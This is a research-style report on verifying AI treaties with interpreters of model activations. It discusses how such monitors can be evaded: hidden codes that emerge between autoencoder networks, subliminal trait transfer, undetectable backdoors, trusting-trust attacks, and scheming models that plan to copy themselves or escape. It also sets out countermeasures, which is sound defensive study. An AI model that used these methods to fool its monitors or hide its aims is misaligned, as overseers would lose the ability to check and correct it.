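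An interpreter is hard to keep secret under a treaty. The host state will want to know what the tool can extract before giving it access to a military model. It can also build a reasonably close copy, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have published their training code and several trained readers. It can also infer a little about which models pass from every verdict it learns. A workable compromise might be to disclose the interpreter's design and permitted questions but withhold its weights and some of its training data. Christiano and colleagues similarly suggest training some reporters on data withheld from the predictor, so that the predictor can't reliably infer what its evaluators can detect.

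### Using several unlike interpreters

An activation that misleads one interpreter may not mislead another that works differently. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses both a probe and an activation oracle to read the same denials of a hidden goal. The oracle had to choose from a fixed set of answers and was not given the text. Christiano and colleagues propose training a varied set of reporters and treating an action as suspect if *any* of them reports tampering. They reason that a reporter that fails will probably say what a human would have said, so a report of tampering from a minority deserves more weight than reassurance from the majority.

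The rule has a price. If five interpreters each raise a false alarm on 5% of honest models, and do so independently, then at least one of them will do so on

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

of honest models. The rule also stops working if developers train any of the interpreters to sound alarming, or to disagree for the sake of variety.

Using genuinely different interpreters can also reduce accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues cite evidence that models explain their own computations better than other models can, so an interpreter from a different family may be harder to fool in the same way but worse at reading. When the interpreter comes from the same family, it is hard to tell whether it is reading or guessing. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that its interpreter starts from the same base model as the one it monitors, and so shares its expectations, and that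 the experiments don't separate reading from guessing. Christiano and colleagues think a varied set of interpreters might work in practice on simpler cases. For large models that carry out their own internal search for ways to reach a goal, as a capable schemer does, they expect it would almost certainly fail.

### Limiting the output limits the damage

Restricting what an interpreter can say may make its answers somewhat more accurate. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* compared five methods on four oracles and found that, when inspectors could list the possible answers beforehand, having the oracle score each one was the most accurate method on all four. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal. A fixed list doesn't prevent manipulation, because the scores still depend on the activations. Its main value is limiting the harm a misled interpreter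 can do.

With a yes-or-no interpreter, the worst result is a false "no" that clears a dangerous model. In a treaty inspection, that may be all a dishonest host state needs, and limiting the interpreter's output does not prevent it. A host state might also benefit from false alarms, because after several of them the inspectors would stop believing the interpreter. But the answer has no effect until a person acts on it, and it is too short to contain a persuasive story.

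A free-text interpreter can give the same false clearance with a convincing explanation attached. For example, it might blame a strange behaviour on faulty training data and send the inspectors looking for that data. Natural language autoencoders already make many false claims about the text a model is processing, so a planted falsehood could look like an ordinary mistake. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise trusting broad themes over details, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens over those that appear once. Both rules are sensible for accidental errors, but a consistent disguise would satisfy them. If another AI reads the report, the text could also contain instructions that the second AI follows.

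An auditing agent with tools can act on a misreading before any person sees it. An early mistake affects where it looks next and may lead it to abandon the right line of inquiry. The agents that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested could also talk with the inspected model, which gives a scheming model a second way to influence them. Even without an adversary, these agents were easy to distract. Those that could search the data from every stage of training did worse than those that had only the first stage, which contained the documents about the invented study. They spent most of their searches on the later stages because they expected the problem to come from there. A host state could distract an agent the same way by handing over more records than anyone asked for. If the agent can run code or edit files on the inspecting state's computers, it could also damage those computers or the evidence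 from other inspections, which would be worse than a false report.

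## Hidden signals that neither network planned

An interpreter's report can also carry information that the people reading it don't see. Hiding information in a message this way is called *steganography*. In a classic example from 1984, two prisoners plan an escape through letters that a warden reads first. The prisoners devise their code for a purpose, but two neural networks that train together can develop a shared code without either having a goal. Making an interpreter short-sighted or goalless would not prevent that.

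### A definition of steganography that does not require a purpose

In the traditional definition, a hidden message is secure if nobody can statistically distinguish the letters that contain it from ordinary letters. The warden therefore needs ordinary letters for comparison. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that no such comparison set exists for the reasoning that language models write. Anyone collecting harmless examples would already have to know which texts hide something. Strange wording isn't a reliable sign either, because training can produce strange text for harmless reasons, and text written in a good code looks normal.

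Their alternative is to compare what two readers can do with the same message. The *receiver* knows the code, if there is one. The *sentinel* is a trusted reader of similar ability who doesn't know it. Both attempt the same task with and without the message, and for each of them

usable information = best score with the message − best score without it

The *steganographic gap* is then

gap = receiver's usable information − sentinel's usable information

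Dividing the gap by the receiver's usable information gives the share of the message's value that the sentinel misses.

In one experiment, a model trained to reason in code words had to track a coin through a series of flips. It used "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Its written reasoning raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points. The same text raised the accuracy of a sentinel that could decode only "Sun" and "Moon" by 37 points, so that sentinel missed (52 − 37) / 52, or about 29%, of the gain. A sentinel that could decode none of the words missed 92% of it.

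These formulas don't include the sender's intentions. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that a positive gap could come from either a deliberate code or a sentinel that is less capable than the receiver. They suggest trying more capable sentinels, since a gap that persists is better evidence of a code. An inspecting state would care about the host state's intentions when deciding how to respond, but either kind of gap means its inspectors are missing something in the report.

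Some signals that look like codes don't count under this definition. Anwar and colleagues recreated the loan experiment from MONA, in which a model learned to pass on its decision through the tone of its summaries. The untrained base model could use the tone at least as well as the trained model could, so there was no positive gap. In the original MONA experiment, the model also began with a tone that others could read, but after much more training it switched to a private scheme that the base model could not use as well as the trained model could.

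The main weakness of the measure is that inspectors have to choose the task, and the wrong choice can miss encoded information. One test used Rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along and leaves digits unchanged. The gap was near zero when the task was to answer questions that depended mostly on the numbers. On the same kind of text, the gap rose sharply with the amount of encoding when the task was to spot remarks about being under evaluation. The measure also misses information that the receiver will use only after the test ends, and a receiver that knows about the test could deliberately do badly on it.

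### How a natural language autoencoder learns to write

In a natural language autoencoder, one network describes activations in text and a second rebuilds them from that text, a process that Anthropic's summary for general readers, *natural language autoencoders*, calls a round trip. The first network is the sender and the second is the receiver. The human inspector has the sentinel's role, reading text that the first network learned to write for the second.

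Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who published Anthropic's design in May 2026, build both networks from copies of the inspected model:

- The *reader* receives a single activation in place of one word in a fixed prompt, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
- The *rebuilder* receives only the description. It keeps the inspected model's layers up to the one where the activation came from, plus a final trained calculation that outputs a list of numbers.

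Training has two stages. In the first, the *warm start*, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each snippet. The reader learns to produce these guesses from the matching activations, and the rebuilder learns to produce the activations from the guesses. In the second stage, the reader writes its own descriptions, and reinforcement learning favors those that let the rebuilder reproduce the original activation most closely. Meanwhile, the rebuilder learns to reconstruct activations more accurately from these descriptions.

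Both networks train to reduce the same error, known as the reconstruction loss:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. To make the result easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the share of variance explained:

share explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A rebuilder that ignored the description and always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8.

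The loss compares the original activation with the rebuilt one and doesn't score the text in between. The description "blue blue Tuesday", or a fluent but entirely false paragraph, would earn full reward if the rebuilder had learned to turn it into the right activation. The warm start keeps the text readable, helped by a penalty on drifting too far in the second stage. Some early runs without the warm start degenerated into garbled text even as the share explained went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues haven't seen hidden codes in their finished autoencoders, but they think enough optimisation would probably produce them eventually.

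Such a code can develop without being planned. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* compares the two networks to players in a signalling game, an idea from the philosopher David Lewis. In these games, the players' shared convention determines what a signal means. If a wording happens to help the rebuilder slightly, training makes the reader use it more. The rebuilder then receives it more often and comes to depend on it.

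### Private codes in small networks

Dingeto found codes of this kind in small networks. He generated stories and marketplace scenes from templates with blanks, so he knew what each activation could contain. He then trained readers and rebuilders in the standard way, changed the descriptions one claim at a time, and checked whether the rebuilt activation got worse. If it did, the rebuilder depended on that claim. Dingeto counts a claim as part of a private code if it is false, the rebuilder depends on it, and the convention is specific to that reader and rebuilder.

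Private codes developed in all five runs. Among claims about the details that carried these codes, the share the rebuilder depended on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true. One code used a detail that came after the activation in the text, so the activation could not have contained it. The reader was filling in that detail as a signal to the rebuilder about something else.

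Suppose an inspected model is planning to copy itself, and the reader writes that a merchant is selling a red lamp. If the rebuilder has learned to associate red lamps with plans to copy, the pair gets a good score even though the inspector learns nothing about the plan.

This training is myopic in Xu and Hubinger's sense, but the codes appeared anyway. It rewards only reconstruction, so neither network had an incentive to protect the model it described.

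Evidence from real language models is more limited. Dingeto also trained a reader for Pythia-160M, a small model with 160 million weights. The rebuilder depended on 48% of the words that the reader reported in the text, but only 6% of them were actually there. The publicly released reader he tested was built for a much larger model. There, the specific details were mostly missing from the activation, and the rebuilder instead got its good score from the general subject of the text.

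### False descriptions can score almost as well as true ones

A robustness study in 2026 tested how much a reader depends on the guesses Claude writes for the warm start. The researchers used Anthropic's released code on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, but trained on 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. Their normal version explained 0.70 of the variance, versus 0.75 in Anthropic's run. They then changed only Claude's guesses.

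In the first experiment, the researchers ended every guess with a line inspired by the Roman senator Cato, "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the reader reliably added this line to its descriptions. The line disappeared within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, about 12% of the total. It was the same every time, so it took up space in a length-limited description without helping the rebuilder.

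The bias in the second experiment should have been harder to remove, because Claude worked a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves, for example by comparing an unfinished list to Carthage's merchant networks. Carthage appeared in 9% of descriptions after 100 rounds and 0.6% after 200. At the end, 2 in 1,000 mentioned it, neither with any affection, so training does remove biases that waste words.

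The third experiment replaced Claude's guesses with falsehoods. The researchers told Claude to identify what mattered in each snippet and then write related nonsense that was entirely false. Claude mostly managed this, though it almost always quoted the end of the snippet correctly. A snippet about a Latin American textile craft, for instance, led Claude to claim that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. These are the results, with Claude Opus 4.8 judging how many of the reader's claims about 1,000 new texts were plausible, meaning true of the text:

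| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Share of variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The false-start version nearly caught up with the normal version in reconstruction, but 99.3% of its statements remained implausible. An inspector who saw only the reconstruction scores would have thought the two versions were about equally good. The normal version became less accurate during reinforcement learning, even as its reconstruction improved.

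The researchers suggest two explanations. First, a few true details, particularly the final word, may be enough to rebuild most of an activation, and even the false descriptions tended to get the final word right. This explanation is supported by a version that reached 0.67 when its warm start used only the last paragraph of each guess, which describes the end of the snippet. Second, the falsehoods may follow a pattern. If Claude tells one kind of lie about recipes and another about sports, the rebuilder can infer the subject from the lie.

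The study is limited to one small, rather old model and a small set of documents, and its judge assessed claims about the text, not about the model's internal states. Even its normal reader was much less accurate than Anthropic's reader for Claude Opus 4.6, whose claims were plausible 64% of the time for broad themes, 28% for named people or things, and 24% for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training instead of rising. But Anthropic's more accurate reader had the lower reconstruction score, 0.61, which is further evidence that the score doesn't measure truth.

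The Carthage results are reassuring about slogans but less so about consistent mislabelling. Whoever supplies the warm start could describe every escape plan as a "routine backup". Unlike the line about Carthage, this label would vary with the activation and help the rebuilder, so training would be unlikely to remove it. Nobody has tested this case, but an inspecting state should probably write its own warm-start descriptions.

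A reader's descriptions can also match the right activation without helping anyone check a particular claim. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* used a released rebuilder as a stand-in for a human inspector. The rebuilder picked the correct description over descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It picked the correct description over a copy with one claim falsified in only 60.2% of 35 cases. The standard error was 6.7 points, so the difference from 50% could be chance. A human inspector would probably do worse, because the rebuilder could compare each description with the real activation.

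Training can reward truth directly. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that an extra 50 rounds of training, in which another language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, made claims about the text substantially more accurate. When the experimenters used this reward throughout a long training run, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The judging model can also check only claims that the text confirms or refutes. It can't check a claim that the inspected model intends to deceive its operators, so the most important statements in a treaty inspection would not benefit directly.

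Longer training on reconstruction isn't a substitute. In the same experiments, every score improved in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the readers got worse at reporting the historical period of a text and the method behind a mathematical answer. This is probably because these facts did little to help the rebuilder, so other material took their place.

### Traits can pass between models through unrelated data

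A model can also pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs seem unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a set-up in which a "teacher" model, instructed to be obsessed with cats, continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A "student" model then trains on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers with an enthusiastic pun about cats.

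Cloud and colleagues explain this through a shared starting point. In a simplified version of the argument, both models begin with weights θ, and the teacher's love of cats shifts its weights by a small amount δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. One training step that moves the student's output toward the teacher's changes the student's weights by

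η Jᵀ J δ

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's shift is η‖Jδ‖², which is never negative. So the student moves toward the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the training data is about. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J and the argument fails.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that the two models need the same starting weights to link the same biases to the same patterns in the data. It adds that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier work traced the signal to the rare places where teachers with different traits would write different tokens, and masking those tokens mostly stopped the transfer.

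More recent experiments show that a shared start helps but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of students on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal. They compared these with control students, which trained on numbers from models without the preference. This table shows how many students ended up more likely to name the animal than every control student, and the median rise in that likelihood among them:

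| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the smallest of these shares is well above chance. In a second method, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. Tang and colleagues also found that the signal can be very simple. Numbers drawn at random, with the same frequencies as the teacher's, kept 40 to 92% of the transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo models. Most of the work tested preferences for animals, which are much simpler than a hidden objective, in models with 160 million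 weights.

An inspected model can't pass a trait to an interpreter in this way during an inspection if the interpreter's weights are frozen. The risk comes earlier, when developers train the interpreter on text that another model wrote, as they do in the warm start. Screening that text for suspicious content may not help, because Cloud and colleagues filtered out explicit references to the animal and the trait still passed. An inspecting state could reduce the risk by not training its interpreter on text from the host state's models or closely related ones.

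### Rewriting the report

The simplest test for a hidden code is to have another model rewrite the description and check whether the rebuilder can still reconstruct the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, and the effect didn't grow during training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that, for the released reader, having an uninvolved model rewrite the description harmed reconstruction only 2.1% as much as substituting a description of another activation. These results make it unlikely that the readers rely on codes in word order or particular phrasings.

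Anwar and colleagues tested whether rewriting a text disrupts codes hidden in it. They taught a model six ways to signal an applicant's nationality in a loan summary, then measured how often the model could still decode the right decision after a gentle or an aggressive rewrite. Without the code, the applicant's finances alone allow about 70% accuracy.

| Code | No rewrite | Gentle rewrite | Aggressive rewrite |
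|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive voice | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or invented risk categories | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| The same facts interpreted well or badly | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last two codes survived because they are part of the summary's meaning, which a good paraphrase keeps. The aggressive rewrite also damaged the content of 16% of the summaries checked, in one case changing annual expenses to monthly ones. Anwar and colleagues planted these codes deliberately, and a code that emerges by itself may be messier and easier to disrupt.

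Dingeto's private codes are also part of the text's meaning. If a red lamp stands for a plan to copy, a faithful paraphrase or French translation still mentions a red lamp. The rewriting tests on real autoencoders therefore provide little evidence about codes made of false claims, which are the codes most likely to mislead an inspector.

### Using an independent rebuilder

A better test for such codes is to give the descriptions to a second rebuilder that has never trained with the reader. When Dingeto did this, the share of coded claims that mattered to the rebuilding fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. The true claims still mattered, so the second rebuilder wasn't simply worse. The pattern held when he trained the second rebuilder on differently phrased sentences. In Anwar and colleagues' terms, the original rebuilder is the receiver, the new one is the sentinel, and the task is to rebuild the activation.

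This test is practical for an inspection because it doesn't require anyone to know the inspected model's objectives. But the independent rebuilder has to be a good substitute for a human reader. In another experiment by Anwar and colleagues, GPT-4.1 learned to write its reasoning in a cipher. Sentinels built from GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than those built from GPT-5, perhaps because models from the same family share tendencies. A rebuilder related to the reader might also decipher a code that no person could, and the test would then miss it.

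The test also needs to compare rebuilders, because a good score from one proves little. Dingeto simulated an adversary that replaced a true word in a description with a false one, choosing the replacement that hurt the reconstruction score least. This removed about 87% of the penalty for lying. His other remedy was to train the inspected model to keep chosen content easy for probes to find. This prevented the codes altogether in his small networks.

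### Intervening on the inspected model

Inspectors can also check a claim by changing it and seeing whether the inspected model's behaviour changes to match. The method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues has four steps:

1. Edit the claim in the reader's description.
2. Have the rebuilder turn the original and the edited description into activations.
3. Subtract the first activation from the second.
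4. Add a scaled copy of the difference to the inspected model's activation at the same token, and let the model continue.

The experimenters tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a prompt like the one that led o3 to give a rewarded even number instead of an odd one. Claude also almost always gave an even number, and it never mentioned the reward, although the reader's descriptions did. When the experimenters changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the resulting difference to Claude's activations, it gave odd numbers much more often. A random change to the activations had less effect.

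In this kind of check, inspectors use the ordinary meaning of a description to predict what the model will do, so a private code should fail. For example, if changing a red lamp to a blue vase makes the model stop copying itself, the description means something other than what its words ordinarily mean.

A failed check is harder to interpret. The edit that turned the rabbit rhyme into a mouse rhyme often failed, possibly because the plan was spread over several tokens or mattered more at a different layer. The odd-number behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the experimenters couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. In a treaty inspection, inspectors would need the host state's permission to run altered versions of its model, and a place to run them that the model couldn't escape from even if it really planned to. Inspectors can also test only the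 claims the reader makes, so if a description leaves out the plan, they have nothing to edit.

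## When one state built both systems

The proposed restrictions on an interpreter rest on the idea that a system with no aims of its own has no reason to lie. But the host state does have long-term goals, and it may want its model cleared whatever the model is for. If the state built both the model and the interpreter, it could have arranged the interpreter's answer years before, just as a dishonest shopkeeper can set scales to read heavy. This could happen even if the interpreter is short-sighted, has no goals and is confined to one task.

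### A flaw that the source code doesn't show

The programmer Ken Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how a builder can hide a flaw from everyone who checks the design. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into the executable that a computer runs. The compiler is a program too, and programmers use the old compiler to build each new one. Thompson exploited this in three steps:

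1. He changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled the login program of the Unix operating system, it made that program accept a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed.
2. He added a second change, which took effect whenever the compiler compiled a compiler. It put both changes into the new copy.
3. He built this compiler once, installed it as the official one, and deleted both changes from the source code.

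The source code was then clean, but every compiler built from it still contained both changes, and the login program still accepted the password. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people who use code they don't trust. He added that these flaws get harder to detect in lower layers, such as the instructions built into hardware.

Developers also build interpreters with the help of earlier AI systems. A host state's language model might write the descriptions that its interpreter trains on. If that model never describes one kind of aim, the interpreter could learn never to mention it, and so could any later interpreter that trains on the first one's reports. Subliminal learning can also pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to it. Inspectors could read every line of the training software and find nothing wrong. They are also worse off than Thompson's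 readers, because someone who confirms that a compiler matches its source code can read the source to learn what the compiler does, but no comparable document describes what a neural network has learned.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A *backdoor* is a hidden feature that lets anyone with a secret key change a system's output. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The bank tests the program on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. It can sell this service to the bank's customers.

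Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can make such a backdoor undetectable. Their two main results differ in what the checker is allowed to see.

- *Black-box:* the checker can try any inputs and see the outputs, but can't look inside. A trainer can put a backdoor into any model whatever, and no efficient checker will find even one input on which the model differs from the clean version. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist.
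- *White-box:* the checker sees every weight and all the training data. A trainer can still hide a backdoor while running the agreed procedure on the agreed data, by tampering only with the random numbers that the procedure uses. The proof assumes that computers can't efficiently solve certain mathematical problems, and it covers only two simple kinds of network, each with a single layer of random features.

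An "efficient" checker is one whose running time doesn't grow too steeply as the model gets larger. A checker with unlimited time, which no state has, might find the backdoor.

This kind of backdoor could work even better in a treaty inspection than at a bank. The bank's customers have to alter their own applications, whereas the host state builds the model whose activations the interpreter reads, so it could supply both the backdoor and the activations that trigger it. The interpreter would be accurate on every model the inspecting state tried, but would clear the model whose activations carried the key. The proofs don't show that engineers could train a language model to produce such activations, so this attack remains hypothetical.

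The white-box result is also limited. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which a trained language model doesn't have, and that the proof came with no test on any real network design. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to any training method, if the trainer then scrambles the finished network so that nobody can follow how it works. The scrambling depends on a cryptographic tool that is still impractical, and an inspecting state could refuse to accept a scrambled interpreter. So nobody has proved that a backdoor in an activation oracle with billions of weights could survive a full examination. But a state that can't make sense of those weights learns little more from them than a black-box checker would know, and the black-box proof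 covers every model.

Goldwasser and colleagues also consider ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. The inspecting state could train the interpreter a little further, but some of their backdoors survive this. It could also add random noise to the activations before the interpreter reads them, which works if the inspecting state knows how small the host state's changes are. But a host state that expects the noise can make larger changes, and enough noise to mask those might make the interpreter useless on honest models too.

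### Blind spots that nobody intended

A host state that isn't trying to cheat can also build an interpreter that misses what matters. Every network develops its own internal code during training, so a pattern of activations that stands for escape in one network may mean nothing in another. Current interpreters often start as copies of the inspected model, or of its base model, because such copies already have that code. An obvious next step is to specialise the oracle by training it on activations from the model it will inspect. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* tested this in July 2026 and found that the specialised oracles performed worse.

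The experimenters trained 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, to play the guessing game Taboo. Each copy had one of five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Half gave clues and half refused to help. In each half, some copies trained only on the game and the others on an even mix of the game and ordinary chat. They then trained an oracle on activations from each copy, and one more on activations from the original Qwen3-8B. All the oracles trained in the same way on the same kinds of question, so they differed only in which model supplied the activations.

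To test an oracle, the experimenters took activations from a Taboo model in five situations. They asked the model for a hint, pressed it to reveal the word, made it give a fixed reply such as "I understand", told it to think of the word silently, or asked it something unrelated, such as a sum. The oracle then had to name the secret word. The contrast was clearest for models that gave clues and had trained only on the game:

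| Source of the oracle's training activations | Named the exact word | Named the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The specialised oracle was worst at finding the secret word of the model it was trained on, which should have been the easiest word for it to find. An oracle trained on a "leaf" model could still often find "moon" in a "moon" model. The experimenters also trained models that had both secrets. On these, the leaf oracles gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the moon oracles did the reverse. The blind spot therefore came from the oracle's training, not from the model it was reading.

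The missing word was still present inside the oracle. When the Taboo models were giving hints, a linear probe on a late layer of a leaf oracle identified which of the five words a model was hiding with 93% accuracy, compared with 94% for the oracle trained on the original model. But when the experimenters used each oracle's own output layer to turn those internal states into words, "leaf" typically ranked about 8,800th for the leaf oracle and 3rd for the other. The probe's accuracy may partly come from recognising the individual Taboo models instead of their words, a problem that the paper raises for similar probes. Removing the oracle's trained adjustments from layers 18 to 23 did the most to bring the word back, which suggests the training changed how the oracle turned its internal information into an answer. The specialised oracles were often confident when wrong, so asking several times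 and keeping the consistent answers might not help.

The experiments don't show why this happens. One plausible reason is that the secret word left a trace in all of the activations the oracle trained on, whatever the question was. Because the word never helped to tell one answer from another, the oracle may have learned to ignore it. If this is right, a specialised oracle would be especially likely to miss a hidden objective that affects everything a model does.

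The study covers five nouns and a single base model, and a noun is far simpler than an objective. Every oracle did worse on the models that refused to help, and the gaps were smaller, though the specialised oracles still had no reliable advantage. The effect may also not be universal, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their natural language autoencoder for the biased Claude Haiku 3.5 from the biased model itself, and it helped auditors find the underlying motive.

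This result complicates the advice to build the interpreter only after the host state has fixed the model's weights. A new oracle trained on activations from those final weights is the kind that failed here. The most successful oracle was trained on the model before it learned any secret. An inspecting state might do better to train its oracle on an earlier version of the model and then use it on the final one. But the host state would have to supply that version, and the inspecting state would have to trust the host state's account of when the suspect training began.

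### Who should build the interpreter?

Nuclear inspectors face a similar question about their measuring equipment. Keith Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, distinguishes *authentication*, which assures the inspecting side that the displayed results are genuine, from *certification*, which assures the host side that the equipment gives away no secrets. An *information barrier* consists of technology and procedures meant to satisfy both sides. For example, a detector might measure a warhead in detail but display only whether it matches what the host declared.

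UK government documents require that both sides approve such equipment, and that it be unable to acquire sensitive information or do anything beyond the agreed tasks. This is close to the definition of a single-task interpreter, so states might well insist on one to protect their secrets, even if they weren't worried about its goals.

An interpreter could come from at least four builders, and each choice leaves someone with a problem:

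| Builder | Inspecting state's main worry | Host state's main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | A backdoor, or a blind spot that suits the host | Few worries |
| Inspecting state | Too little access to the host's model to train a good interpreter | Stolen secrets and false accusations |
| Both jointly | The host knows the interpreter well enough to practise against it | The rival's engineers learn how its model works |
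| A third party | A builder that lacks skill or favours the host | A builder that leaks secrets or favours the inspecting state |

An inspecting state that builds its own interpreter needn't fear a backdoor from the host, but it can't copy the host's model without the host's weights. A state is unlikely to send a military model's weights to a rival for inspection, so the inspecting state would probably have to build the interpreter at a site that both sides guard.

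Slides from the UK government (2012) describe a compromise from a 2010 inspection exercise with Norway, in which the host supplied and operated the equipment to protect its security but agreed to random selection and confirmatory inspection. With physical devices, random selection can mean that the host brings several of the same type, and the inspectors choose one to use and another to take apart. Random selection is much less useful for an interpreter because every copy has the same weights. A backdoor would be in all of them, and taking one apart might not reveal it. Random selection would mainly protect against tampering with the computers that run the interpreter.

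Past treaties give some idea of which arrangements states accept. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, published by Uppsala University, counted 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms-control agreements. In 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms, the parties inspected each other. In multilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other in 53% of mechanisms, a body created by the treaty carried out the inspections in 26%, and an outside body did in 21%. Institutional bodies carried out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections, which follow a suspicion of cheating, although they account for only 21% of all mechanisms.

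These numbers are small, and they cover who inspected but not who made the instruments. Still, if the United States and China followed precedent, each would inspect the other's models itself. An outside body might be most useful when the two disagreed about a finding. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral oversight and preparing an international inspectorate for the long term.

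Harack and colleagues recommend developing important parts of verification jointly or in the open. They point out that American and Soviet technical teams built and tested nuclear verification methods together during the Cold War. Open development would also let outsiders look for flaws, with large cash prizes for finding one. For advanced computer chips, they think joint manufacture may be the only option, because nobody can examine a finished chip thoroughly without destroying it. An interpreter can be copied and studied without damage, but nobody can study one thoroughly either.

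Joint work of this kind is slow. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He argues that AI needs much shorter cycles, beginning with joint or parallel tests before either side's negotiating position hardens. He also suggests a panel trusted by both sides, which could run the sensitive tests, keep the methods secret and publish the conclusions with their margins of uncertainty. An interpreter would suit such tests well, since two states could try one on harmless open models long before they agreed to inspect anything secret.

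### Rebuilding the interpreter from its recipe

Thompson's attack does have a remedy. David A. Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)*, describes a method that he developed in his 2009 dissertation from an idea by Henry Spencer. In the simplest case, where programmers normally use a compiler to build its own next version, the method has three steps:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler.
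2. Use the program that results to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the outcome, bit for bit, with the suspect compiler's executable.

The program from step 1 will normally have different bits from the suspect compiler, because the second compiler translates differently. But it should *behave* in the same way, because it comes from the same source code, so in step 2 it should produce exactly the bits that an honest compiler would. If the bits match, the source code accurately represents the suspect executable. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack. (Attackers also make mistakes. According to Wheeler, Thompson's altered compiler grew by one byte every time it compiled itself, and colleagues noticed the oddity.)

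The nearest equivalent for an interpreter is to retrain it. Instead of source code, the inspecting state would use what Harack and colleagues call a training plan, which contains the data, algorithms, settings and either the starting weights or a checkable source of random numbers. The state would follow the plan on its own computers and compare the resulting weights with those of the interpreter the host supplied. This would take little computing for the last stage of training an activation oracle, which typically took about 18 hours on a single chip in the Taboo study.

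The comparison is less exact than it is for compilers. Harack and colleagues warn that hardware noise can make two runs of the same plan differ slightly, and that exact repetition may not yet be possible on the most advanced chips. If the two states agree to overlook small differences, a host state may be able to hide a small deliberate change among them.

Even an exact match wouldn't rule out the white-box backdoor, since its trainer follows the agreed plan and tampers only with the random numbers. An inspecting state that reused those numbers would rebuild the backdoor along with everything else. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the checker could supply the numbers, the trainer could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them together. The last option would suit two rivals. Each state commits to a secret string of random bits, they reveal the strings,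 and software combines them:

shared bits = host's bits XOR inspecting state's bits

XOR gives 1 where the two bits differ and 0 where they are the same. The shared bits are random as long as at least one state chose its own bits at random, so neither has to trust the other.

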